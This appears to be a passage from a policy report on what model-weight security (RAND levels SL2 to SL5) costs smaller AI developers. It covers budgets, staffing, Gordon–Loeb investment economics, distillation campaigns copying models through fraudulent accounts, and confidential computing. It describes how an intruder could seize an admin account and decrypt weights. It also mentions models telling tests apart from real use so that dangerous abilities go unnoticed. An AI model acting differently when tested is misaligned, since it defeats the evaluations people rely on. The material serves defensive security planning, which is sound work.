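IANS and Artico Search's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), a survey by a research firm and a recruiter, covered 587 companies' chief information security officers. On average, these companies spent 10.9 percent of their technology budget and 0.69 percent of their revenue on security. Security's share of technology spending had risen from 8.6 percent in 2020 to 11.9 percent in 2024 before falling to 10.9 percent.

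A second survey, of large retail and hospitality firms, found a similar share of revenue but a much lower share of technology spending. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* gives the averages as 0.75 percent and 5.8 percent. (These are hard to reconcile with the survey's average for technology spending, 3.9 percent of revenue, since 0.75 is nearly a fifth of 3.9. The averages probably hide large differences between firms.)

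The 30-person start-up's nearest equivalent to a technology budget is its $2 million computing bill. Spending 10.9 percent of that on security would come to $218,000 a year, and 5.8 percent would come to $116,000. SL2 costs about $229,000 a year after the first year, so a start-up that spends the same share as companies at the higher benchmark can roughly afford it. The cheapest version of SL3 averages $782,000 a year over three years, more than three times the $218,000.

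A company that spends 0.69 percent of its revenue on security needs revenue of $113 million to cover $782,000. Jones's *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (2026) reports that, in the 2026 edition of the CISO survey, companies with revenue of up to $100 million have security budgets of about $1 million. That would pay for the cheap version of SL3, but it also has to cover everything else the company protects. A start-up with $8 million to spend is also at the bottom of that group, and many start-ups are too small to have a CISO to survey.

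Budget growth won't close the gap quickly. Hinton's *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (2026) reports that security budgets grew in 2026 by an average of 14 percent at venture-backed companies and 1 percent at non-profits and government bodies. At 14 percent a year, a start-up would take about ten years to get from $218,000 to $782,000. At 1 percent, a non-profit starting from the same sum would take well over a century.

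### A leading laboratory's estimate

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected "roughly 5-10% of employees" to work on security or closely related tasks under its ASL-3 standard. This share of staff is the closest thing to a price from a leading laboratory. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own set of protections against criminal groups, corporate spies and other attackers, but not against states that target the company specifically.

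The estimate is from May 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the existing ASL-3 protections as a minimum. For future models, it drops fixed lists of controls and asks developers to make a strong argument that their protections are good enough. The 5 to 10 percent is therefore best read as what one company expected in 2025, and it may no longer apply.

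Anthropic's ASL-3 is also easier to meet than RAND's SL3 in one respect, because it doesn't cover employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. Covering those employees adds to the cost of SL3.

For a 30-person start-up, 5 to 10 percent of staff means two or three people, far fewer than RAND's minimum of 24. This difference accounts for much of the uncertainty about what SL3 would cost a small start-up. At a company with 240 to 480 employees, 24 people would be a normal share.

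### The price as a share of the budget

The table shows the yearly cost of each level as a percentage of the developer's existing budget, with one-off costs spread over three years. A developer at 100 percent would have to double its budget or stop doing everything else.

| Developer | Staff | Computing per year | Budget per year | SL3 | SL4, priced parts | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | 15 | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | 45–215% | At least 498% | More than 530% |
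| Early start-up | 8 | $0.4 million | $2.0 million | 34–161% | At least 376% | More than 400% |
| 30-person start-up | 30 | $2 million | $7.9 million | 10–46% | At least 96% | More than 100% |
| Open-weight non-profit | 100 | $10 million | $29.8 million | 6–26% | At least 28% | No estimate |
| Open-weight company | 200 | $60 million | $99.5 million | 5–23% | At least 11% | No estimate |
| Mistral | 1,000 (assumed) | Its own machines | €1 billion (assumed) | 1–5% | At least 2% | No estimate |

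The range for SL3 comes from the low and high versions of the worked budget. The low version includes the larger of two security staff or 5 percent of all employees, and the high version includes the larger of five or 10 percent. The SL4 column uses low prices throughout and RAND's minimum security team. It leaves out the special hardware, so it can be lower than the high estimate for SL3.

SL5 has no overall price. For the three smallest developers, the entries include only the SL4 minimum and the cost of keeping two people on site for 50 hours a week, which is already more than they can afford. For the larger developers, the sealed building could easily cost more than everything else combined, so a percentage of their budgets that left it out would be meaningless.

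Two rows rest on simplifying assumptions. Mistral's row converts euros to dollars at one to one, which slightly overstates its burden if the euro is worth more. It also includes no extra charge for dedicated machines, on the assumption that Mistral shares its machines with nobody. The row for the open-weight company is based on American wages and security standards. A Chinese developer of the same size would pay different salaries and couldn't get through US government programmes just by paying.

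**The early start-up's row works like this.** Eight employees at $197,600 cost $1.58 million, and $400,000 of computing brings the budget to $1.98 million. In the low version of SL3, the start-up pays the following each year:

- $395,000 for two security staff
- $83,000 for its share of an outside response team
- $125,000 for outside testers
- $13,000 for tools
- $33,000 for a third of the cost of building the narrow interface
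- $9,000 for background checks and training
- $20,000 for dedicated machines, which add 5 percent to the computing bill

The total is $678,000, or 34 percent of $1.98 million. The same steps with the high prices give $3.2 million, or 161 percent.

Start-ups usually measure such costs in months of funding. If the 30-person start-up has 18 months of funding, the low version of SL3 would reduce that to about 16 months and the high version to about 12. Even the low version would reduce the early start-up's funding from 18 months to 13. SL4 would leave the 30-person start-up with nine months at most.

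A start-up with valuable weights and patient investors could accept a painful 10 percent increase in costs, but probably not a 46 percent increase. The 30-person start-up is therefore close to the smallest that can afford SL3, and only if the low prices hold. For SL4, a developer would need a budget of more than $100 million a year for the priced parts alone to take up no more than a tenth of it.

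SL2 is much more affordable. Averaged over three years, it costs the 30-person start-up about $253,000 a year, or 3 percent of its budget. Most of this cost would be the same for smaller organisations, so SL2 would take about 13 percent of the early start-up's budget and 17 percent of the university lab's.

Open-weight developers can often stop near that level. A 30-person developer that combined SL2 with the OC3 measures for its training pipeline would pay about $458,000 a year, or 6 percent of the same $7.9 million. For open-weight developers, the SL3 column in the table applies only to weights they have not yet released or have decided to hold back.

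### Why the smallest pay the largest share

About $649,000 of the early start-up's $678,000 in security costs would stay the same if the company had more employees or a larger computing bill. Round-the-clock coverage takes 8,760 hours a year at a company of any size. The narrow interface takes about as much engineering for five researchers as for 50, and outside testers need weeks to examine even a small system.

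A simple formula captures this:

share of budget = fixed cost ÷ budget + variable share

For the early start-up, fixed security costs are $649,000, or 33 percent of its $1.98 million budget. Variable costs, which cover checks, training and dedicated machines, add only 1.5 percent. If the company doubled its staff and computing, its total security costs would rise by only 4 percent, to $707,000, and their share of the budget would fall from 34 to 18 percent.

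The formula works only over a limited range of company sizes, because larger companies need larger security teams. In the low version, two people are enough for up to 40 employees, and beyond that the team grows with the company.

In the high version, growth helps much less. A security team of 10 percent of the staff, paid twice the normal rate, costs the equivalent of a fifth of the payroll. Dedicated machines add another fifth to the computing bill. A developer that rents its computing would never spend less than about 20 percent of its budget on security, however large it became. Negotiating a lower price for dedicated machines would help a developer with a $100 million budget more than further growth would.

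The CISO survey shows that security budgets also grow more slowly than revenue at ordinary companies. Jones reports security budgets of more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. A $30 million budget would be 0.3 percent of revenue for a $10 billion company, while a $1 million budget would be 1 percent for a company with $100 million in revenue.

If Mistral spent €800 million of its €1 billion on computing, the usual 10.9 percent of that for security would come to about €87 million a year. This is well above the high estimate for SL3, about €49 million for a company of 1,000 people. At the same rate, the 30-person start-up's security budget would cover less than a third of the low estimate for SL3.

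### Finding the people

The median CISO in the United States earned $397,000 in total in 2026, according to Townsend's *2026 CISO Salary Report* (2026). The high version of the SL3 budget allows almost the same amount, $396,000 a year, for each member of the security team, and the low version allows half that.

A start-up doesn't need an executive with that title, and it may pay part of the salary in shares. But the specialist in state hacking whom RAND wants on the team can easily find work at a larger company. Townsend also found that CISOs who oversaw all seven of the survey's AI security functions were twice as likely to get a raise of more than 10 percent, so the experience AI developers most need is apparently getting more expensive.

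Small teams are already short of people. IANS and Artico Search asked CISOs whether they had enough staff to carry out their plans:

| Size of security team | Adequately staffed | Stretched thin | Somewhat or significantly understaffed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 6% | 23% | 72% |
| 10 to 50 | 10% | 43% | 47% |
| 50 to 99 | 23% | 49% | 29% |
| 100 or more | 22% | 59% | 19% |

(Some rows add up to 101 percent because of rounding.) CISOs with large teams have as much reason to say they need more staff as those with small teams, so this incentive doesn't explain the difference. A small team has to cover the same basic functions as a large one, but has too few people to assign a specialist to each. CISOs said that staff shortages delayed or cancelled security projects and hurt morale.

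More money would help only partly. Steve Martano, a partner at Artico Search, said that CISOs often have a budget for tools but not for the staff to use them properly. SL3 depends more on staff than ordinary security does. Staff account for 37 percent of the average security budget in 2026, according to Hinton. They account for about half of the low SL3 budget, and for over 90 percent if the start-up hires RAND's full team of 24.

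Keeping one security employee on duty at all times takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If security staff make up 5 to 10 percent of a company, it needs 50 to 100 employees to have five of them, and those five would do nothing except wait for alerts.

Smaller developers can buy this kind of monitoring from an outside firm, as the worked budget assumes. IANS and Artico Search found that smaller organisations commonly outsource it. An outside analyst can recognise stolen credentials or known malware, but may not know whether it is normal for a particular researcher to load an old checkpoint at midnight, so someone inside the company still has to judge that.

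A two-person team also has gaps during the day. Suppose each person is away for 30 of the year's 260 working days, at random. One of them would be alone on about 53 days, and both would be away on three or four. So on more than a fifth of working days, the security team couldn't provide two people to approve anything. If one resigned, the company would lose half its security staff until it found a replacement.

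AI may reduce the amount of security work. In the 2026 survey that Hinton describes, 53 percent of CISOs expected AI to reduce their need for additional staff. But 69 percent expected their need for existing staff to stay the same, and 81 percent expected demand for new roles and skills. A tool that sorts alerts would help a start-up with two security employees, but the start-up would still need both employees.

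Even Anthropic has had to choose between security projects. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes a project to test what its research would be like under extreme security. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to use the resources for more general security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much such practices would reduce productivity. It had not focused on matching physical security, "in favor of other work". Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it presumably didn't make these choices for lack of cash. It was more likely short of experienced people and their time, and smaller developers have to recruit from the same pool.

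### Conditions in a university

At the low rate, one security employee would take 13 percent of the example university lab's $1.5 million budget, and a CISO on the median American salary would take 26 percent. The lab would struggle to reach SL3 even if a donor paid for it. It might be unable to offer such salaries, because university pay scales rarely allow a security engineer to earn more than the professor in charge. Employees paid from a three-year grant would also have to look for another job when it ended.

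People also come and go too quickly for RAND's staff screening. Suppose the 15-person lab has a professor, an engineer, nine doctoral students on five-year programmes and four visitors who each stay for six months. About two new doctoral students and eight visitors would arrive each year, so the lab would have to check and train ten newcomers annually. Each check costs only $200 to $1,000, but if it took four weeks, a visitor would spend about 15 percent of their stay waiting for access to the model. RAND's second screening, after six months, would come as they were leaving.

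Foreign collaborators make this harder. A commercial screening firm may have little access to records in a student's home country. Partners at other universities use computers that the lab doesn't manage and can't inspect. The narrow interface would be enough for some joint projects, but not for studying the model's internals, which is a common reason for a university to have the weights.

The lab also has little control over its network. Universities let students and guests connect their own devices, and a professor can't change that for the whole campus. On a shared computing cluster, administrators whom the lab neither hires nor screens can usually read any unencrypted files. SL3 calls for machines that nobody else uses, so the lab would have to leave the cluster. If it had been getting its $300,000 of computing for free, it would have to start paying for it, which would add another 20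 percent of its budget to the cost of SL3.

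## How much protection is it worth buying?

A 30-person start-up can just about pay for SL3, but it may gain less than it spends. Extra security is worth buying only while each further dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. Most smaller developers reach that limit somewhere between SL2 and the cheap version of SL3. If the model could help someone kill a great many people, much more security is worth buying, but nearly all the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

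### The Gordon–Loeb model

Much of the economics of this question starts from a model that Gordon and Loeb published in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). It uses four quantities:

- L is the potential loss, meaning the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all.
- v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra on security.
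- z is the extra spending.
- S is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

S starts at v and falls as z rises. Each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and no amount of money brings it to zero. The company's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends:

net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

The simplest curve that Gordon and Loeb consider is S = v/(αz + 1), where S is the probability of a breach after spending z, v is the probability with no spending, and α measures how well the spending works. If α is 1 per $1 million, spending $1 million cuts the probability to v/2, $2 million cuts it to v/3, and $3 million cuts it to v/4.

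The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. On this curve, one more dollar lowers the probability of a breach by vα/(αz + 1)². The best spending therefore satisfies

vαL/(αz + 1)² = 1

which rearranges to

z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

Suppose a start-up could lose $50 million, attacks succeed half the time, and α is 1 per $1 million. The square root of 25 is 5, and subtracting 1 gives 4, so the start-up should spend $4 million. That lowers the probability of a breach from 50 to 10 percent and the expected loss from $25 million to $5 million. A fifth million would reduce the expected loss by only about $830,000. If these figures cover three years, $4 million is within the worked budget's range for SL3 ($2.3 million to $11.1 million).

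The best amount to spend depends heavily on how likely an attack is, because L includes that probability. If a theft would cost the start-up $50 million but there is only a one in ten chance that anyone tries, L is $5 million and that amount drops to about $580,000, which is less than the cost of three years of SL2.

Nobody has measured α for model weights, but over a wide range the best level of spending changes proportionally less than α does. In the $50 million example, it rises to $6 million if protection is a quarter as effective and falls to $2.25 million if protection is four times as effective. If α is as low as 0.04, the best spending is zero, because protection reduces the expected loss by too little to justify its cost. The view of RAND's most pessimistic experts about top state operations implies that α is about that low at SL5.

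### The 37 percent rule

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves, a company should never spend more than about 37 percent (1/e) of its expected loss. The ceiling for the simple curve above is 25 percent, and the start-up in the example spends 16 percent. Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the university where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, recommends the 37 percent limit to executives as a budget benchmark.

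On their other family of curves, information that is already very exposed costs so much to protect that the best amount to spend falls back to zero. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending makes sense only if the probability of a breach is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. The probability is likely above that range for a training method that a dozen former employees know.

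The 37 percent ceiling doesn't hold for every curve. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives one that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but calls for spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition allows curves that bring the figure arbitrarily close to 100 percent. Willemson's curves describe threats that a company can almost entirely remove at a known price. If $24 million removed a threat with an expected loss of $25 million, and each dollar worked as well as the last, the company should spend all $24 million.

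Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which used curves where early spending achieves little. Those curves seem to fit weight security better, because closing half the routes to the weights may hardly slow an attacker who needs only one.

For a small company, fixed costs are a bigger problem than either counterexample. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has basic security and can add to it a dollar at a time, but most of the cost of SL3 is fixed. With an expected loss of $4 million, the best amount to spend under their formula is $1 million, or 25 percent. If the start-up must also pay $600,000 before any of that spending has an effect, the total rises to 40 percent of the expected loss and is still worth paying. If the fixed costs exceed $1 million, the start-up would do better to buy nothing. A small developer may therefore be right to spend either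 more than the rule's limit or nothing.

### Harm to other people

The calculation so far counts only the developer's own loss. If theft of the same model would cost society $500 million, including the developer's $50 million, the formula gives about $14.8 million. Ten times the loss justifies less than four times the spending because of diminishing returns.

The table shows the formula's results for several potential losses, with v at 0.5 and α at 1 per $1 million. The last column compares them with what the 30-person start-up would pay for each security level over three years. The comparison is rough because a security level is a list of measures, while the curve is based on protection that a company can buy in any dollar amount.

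| Potential loss | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Probability of a breach afterwards | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0 | 0% | 50% | Nothing extra |
| $5 million | $0.6 million | 23% | 32% | SL1 and most of SL2 |
| $8 million | $1.0 million | 25% | 25% | SL2 |
| $50 million | $4.0 million | 16% | 10% | SL3 at fairly low prices |
| $500 million | $14.8 million | 6% | 3% | SL3 at high prices |
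| $1.15 billion | $23.0 million | 4% | 2% | The priced parts of SL4 |

If the developer raised its security spending from $4 million to $14.8 million, the probability of a breach would fall from 10 percent to about 3 percent. The extra $10.8 million would reduce the expected harm to society by about $34 million. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $3.4 million, leaving its owners $7.4 million worse off.

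Harm to people other than the decision maker is an externality. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added externalities to their model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015) and showed that they raise the best level of spending by at most 37 percent of the expected external loss. In the example, that loss is $225 million, so the extra $10.8 million is well below the ceiling of about $83 million. The result limits how much society can reasonably ask a developer to spend, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to spend it.

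Nevo gives an example in which the developer loses almost nothing. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Some of the harm may also fall on rivals, and IAPS counts this among the costs that a company ignores. A thief who sells cheap access to a stolen model takes customers from every company in that market. As Brundage points out, the public may never find out about a breach, and then the company's reputation doesn't suffer either.

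Small companies have one more reason to ignore large losses. The owners of a start-up worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, because the company would go bankrupt before it paid out more. A theft that does $5 billion of damage would therefore cost them no more than one that does $500 million.

Competition makes the gap harder to close voluntarily. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage unless its rivals do the same. Spread over three years, the extra $10.8 million would cost a start-up $3.6 million a year out of a budget of $7.9 million, while its competitors spent the same money on research.

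The richest laboratories' behavior has been largely consistent with this argument, and a ten-person company can fairly ask why it should do more than they do. When Nevo wrote in 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, and OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures for comparable models.

The $14.8 million figure is also less reliable than the $4 million one. Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes a company that cares only about its average loss, but most people would pay more than that to avoid a disaster, so the formula probably gives too low a number for such harms.

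### What a stolen model is worth

Instead of stealing a model, an attacker can wait for a better one, download a free one, or train their own on the target model's outputs. A stolen model is therefore worth only its advantage over the best of these alternatives.

That advantage doesn't last long at the top of the market. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) describes leading models as "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure". GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only four months in 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit over those four months, less than half what it had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch.

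Estimates of how quickly a free equivalent appears vary by source and method. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put it at six to seven months in October. AISI found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

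These figures may make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. The longer estimate is probably the better guide for a thief who wants a model for real work.

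A lag of this kind reduces the value of a theft. Suppose a stolen model is worth $1 million a month more than the best free one at release, and that this advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over seven months. The whole advantage is worth $3.5 million, but only $1.1 million of it is left for a thief who needs three months to get the file. RAND expected an OC3 operation to take several months, so a short lag used to be a good defence in itself. It is less effective against AI agents that can break into a network in a day.

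The same decline reduces the developer's own loss. If L drops from $50 million to $12.5 million, the best level of spending falls from $4 million to $1.5 million. But a start-up that keeps releasing models always has a new one to protect, and the same staff and tools guard all of them. It should therefore base L on all the models it expects to own over the period, rather than on one that will soon be out of date.

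Few smaller developers have even a temporary advantage over the best free models, so criminals have little reason to steal their models for purposes such as hacking. In one test on Epoch AI's list, GLM-5.3, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet distributed into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Free models are also cheap to use for ordinary work. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost.

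### Copying a model through its outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. Someone can also distill another company's model instead of stealing its weights, because they need only an account to get its answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone who had stolen the old model's weights would have to break in again to get the new ones.

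Later accusations were larger. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, describes a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to operators linked to Alibaba. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say distillation is the core of the accused firms' development strategy and saves them a great deal of time and money.

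None of these sources gives the price of a campaign, but at an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost roughly $390,000. That is below the $1 million ceiling for an OC3 operation and about 4% of the $10 million ceiling for OC4. A break-in run entirely by AI might cost even less, though it carries a greater risk of prosecution.

The copier also needs chips and engineers to train the new model, so distillation is mainly an option for other AI companies. A criminal gang that wants to run a model soon would still have to steal one or use a free one.

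The quality of a distilled copy is uncertain. NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot, another Chinese company, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scores 158 and Fable 5 scores 163 on a combined benchmark index that SCSP cites, but SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of copying from those of the firms' own engineering. Brundage expects that distillation sometimes won't be enough and an attacker will still want the weights. Copying also doesn't fully make up for a lack of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

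A start-up that sells access to its model has less reason to guard the weights if competitors can copy the model's value through its outputs. Suppose they could take 60 percent of a $50 million model's value this way. Weight security would then protect only the other $20 million, and the best amount to spend on it would fall from $4 million to about $2.2 million. The start-up should put some of the savings into detecting suspicious accounts, which no RAND security level covers.

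### The case for stopping at SL2 or SL3

A smaller developer can compare two levels by asking how large a loss would justify the difference in price. For the 30-person start-up, the low version of SL3 costs about $529,000 a year more than SL2. If SL3 lowered the yearly probability of theft from 10 to 4 percent, it would pay for itself if a theft would cost the company more than $8.8 million. A theft could easily cost a start-up that much if the weights are its main asset, but probably couldn't if it has adapted a free model.

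SL4 costs at least $6.7 million a year more than the cheap version of SL3. Even if it lowered the yearly probability of theft from 4 to 1 percent, a theft would have to cost the company about $224 million to justify the extra expense. Very few companies of 30 people are worth that much, and those that are could lose most of their value to a better competitor before a state stole their weights.

The probabilities are made up, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If SL4 prevented a theft that was otherwise certain to happen within ten years, cutting the risk by 10 percentage points a year, the loss would still have to exceed $67 million to justify the spending. The start-up would also have to spend nearly its whole budget on SL4, leaving no money to train the next model.

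Intruders in 2026 mostly wanted credentials, customer data and free computing power, and SL2 defends against much of that. Losing a customer's data can also hurt a start-up more than losing a model that will be out of date in a few months.

Cheaper AI-run attacks raise the amount worth spending on security, but not by enough to call for a different security level. In the $50 million example, if better tools raise attackers' success rate against a start-up with no extra security from 50 to 90 percent, the best spending rises from $4 million to $5.7 million, which is still within the range for SL3.

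Brundage wants much stronger protection for some weights but agrees that not every AI system should be tightly secured. For most smaller developers, SL2 is a sensible default, and SL3 is worth considering if the model depends on private data that competitors can't get.

### Small teams with dangerous models

All of this assumes that a theft does limited damage and that the thief has good substitutes for the model. Both assumptions could be wrong for a small team that trains a specialised biological model, for example to predict which changes make a virus spread more easily. Such a model may cost little to train and earn almost nothing, so the danger would not be apparent from the team's budget or revenue.

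Companies already take the general risk seriously. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is far from proof that the models would help. They were also general-purpose models from large companies, so they are only indirect evidence about small specialised ones.

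Two of the usual limits on a thief's gains are weaker here. A product loses its value when a better one appears, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen will be just as able to do so in three years. Distillation is also a poorer substitute for theft if the developer filters what users can ask, because the filters block the answers an attacker wants and stolen weights come without them.

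The sums for such a model are quite different from those for an ordinary product. If its theft carried a one in 1,000 chance of an outbreak that cost $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $1 billion. With the same v and α, the formula would give spending of $21.4 million. That is about 90 percent of the 30-person start-up's entire budget over three years, and far more than a university lab has. The formula probably gives too low a figure for a catastrophe of this kind.

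How much protection is worth buying depends largely on whether someone else could rebuild the model. If the training data and methods are public and a competent group could repeat the work for $1 million, SL4 would stop only people who could steal the model but couldn't train it themselves. That may still be useful, since a lone extremist is more likely than a state to lack those skills. But spending $20 million to guard one copy would make little sense when anyone can download the data and methods. Strong protection is worth most when what makes the model dangerous comes from private data or unpublished experiments.

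A small team may not know whether its model has dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so such abilities can go undetected before release. A narrow biological model is less likely than a chatbot to recognize a test, but testing it properly takes specialists whom most small teams don't employ. The team also has an incentive not to test too thoroughly, because a bad result would mean it needs security it can't afford.

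A rule that matches protection to danger would give roughly the following levels. They are judgments, and a developer with a trusted connection to a state's real target may need more protection.

| Model | What a thief gains | Sensible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Light adaptation of a free model | Almost nothing | SL1, or SL2 if the developer holds customers' data |
| General-purpose model no better than the best free one | Little | SL2 |
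| Model trained on valuable private data | An advantage until competitors catch up | SL3 |
| Model that could help cause mass deaths, with no free equivalent | A dangerous ability that doesn't fade | SL4 or above, or no stored weights at all |

Few teams in the last row could pay for SL4 themselves, and the people it would protect could pay for it only through public funding. These teams can still cheaply leave the most dangerous data out of training, or delete the weights once the experiment is over. A team that needs to keep using the model would have to run it on someone else's secure machines.

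## Can smaller developers rent or share secure infrastructure?

A smaller developer can rent machines in guarded buildings. For little or no extra charge, it can also rent chips that are supposed to hide its weights from the cloud provider. It can't yet rent a facility that would keep out state attackers. Wherever it runs its models, it is still responsible for the security of its own accounts, code, staff and settings.

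### What the provider guards

A start-up that rents machines from a cloud provider gets guarded buildings, working hardware, and software that separates its machines from those of other tenants. The start-up controls the operating system and programs on the machines it rents, so it has to update and configure them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the provider owns the servers and the connections between chips, and that a developer can't check who else has access to them.

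Some start-ups use a hosted service instead, where the provider also runs the model. That saves work, but the provider usually holds a readable copy of the weights.

The table shows who is responsible for what on a rented machine. The last column covers machines with confidential computing, the hardware protection described below.

| What needs protecting | Ordinary machine | Confidential machine |
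|---|---|---|
| Buildings, guards, hardware | Provider | Provider |
| Software that separates tenants | Provider | Provider, but a flaw in it should not expose the weights |
| Operating system, programs, updates | Developer | Developer |
| Accounts and settings | Developer | Developer, including the rules for releasing keys |
| Staff | Each checks its own | The same, but the provider's staff should be unable to read the weights |
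| Copying through the model's answers | Developer | Developer |

A developer's mistake can undo all of the provider's protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example in which an intruder takes over a model owner's Amazon administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes the rule that controls who may use the key, and decrypts the weights.

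Sharing machines also creates risks between tenants. NIST describes a "Trust Dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from either. It warns that if a chip's memory isn't properly cleared after a job, the next tenant may be able to read what is left. The dedicated machines that RAND wants at SL3 largely avoid this problem.

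### How confidential computing works

In the version of confidential computing that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights reach the chip in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. From then on, the key needs much stronger protection than the file.
2. The provider starts an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's operating system can't read. Inside is a program that does nothing except load and run models. It contains no secrets, so everyone involved can inspect it.
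3. The hardware computes hashes of the program and of the software that started it. It signs them in an attestation, together with a temporary public key that the enclave has just created.
4. A key server compares the attestation with the developer's list of approved programs. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only this enclave can read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the AI chip. The chip decrypts them inside its own protected memory and runs the model.

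The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient key server, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the service's rules. A developer that runs its own key server avoids this, but must build the server securely and make it check attestations correctly, which is difficult for a small team. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as requiring a key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it.

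An attestation shows only that the enclave is running the approved program. If that program has a flaw that leaks the weights, the hardware won't prevent the leak. The developer therefore has to check the source code and confirm that the compiled program matches it, ideally with a reproducible build.

Developers don't have to design all of this themselves, because NVIDIA publishes a reference design for running encrypted models on customers' premises. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* explains that the model's developer writes the rules for releasing keys and a key service enforces them.

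This could make SL3's ban on third-party access to the weights easier for a start-up to follow, because it could use an outside host or give customers copies without handing over readable weights. The employee who leaked Mistral's model could have posted only an encrypted file.

### Slowdown and price

Confidential computing slows communication much more than calculation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs on the same eight B200 chips with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they also report the unfavorable results.

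In tests, each command from the processor to the chip took about 12 microseconds longer. A simulated step in generating text needed about 181 commands, and sending them one at a time made the step 2.4 times slower. Recording the commands in advance and sending them as a single command cut the slowdown to 4 percent.

Standard software for running models doesn't yet include all the necessary changes, so results depend heavily on who sets it up. On a single chip, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 35 to 39 percent with unmodified software and under 1 percent after their changes. A start-up without a specialist should expect a loss closer to the unmodified result.

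Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an older chip on a machine rented from Google, which is closer to what a small developer would use. Their ordinary machine produced 12 to 21 percent more output than the confidential one, and they advise reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity. The larger of their two models reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with the protection on and 40 with it off.

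| Chip and task | Cost of the protection | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| B200, running a model, tuned software | About 1–3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, running a model, standard software | 30–40% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, training on eight chips | Usually 10–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| H100 rented from Google | 12–21% more capacity needed | Wang and colleagues |

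*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the slowdown on NVIDIA's H200 shrinks as the chip handles more requests at once and as inputs get longer. A busy service would therefore be slowed less than a researcher who sends one short question at a time.

Prices differ between providers. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of about $1.10 an hour for a machine with one H100. Holori's price tracker, *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price*, lists the ordinary machine at $10.92 an hour, so the surcharge is about 10 percent.

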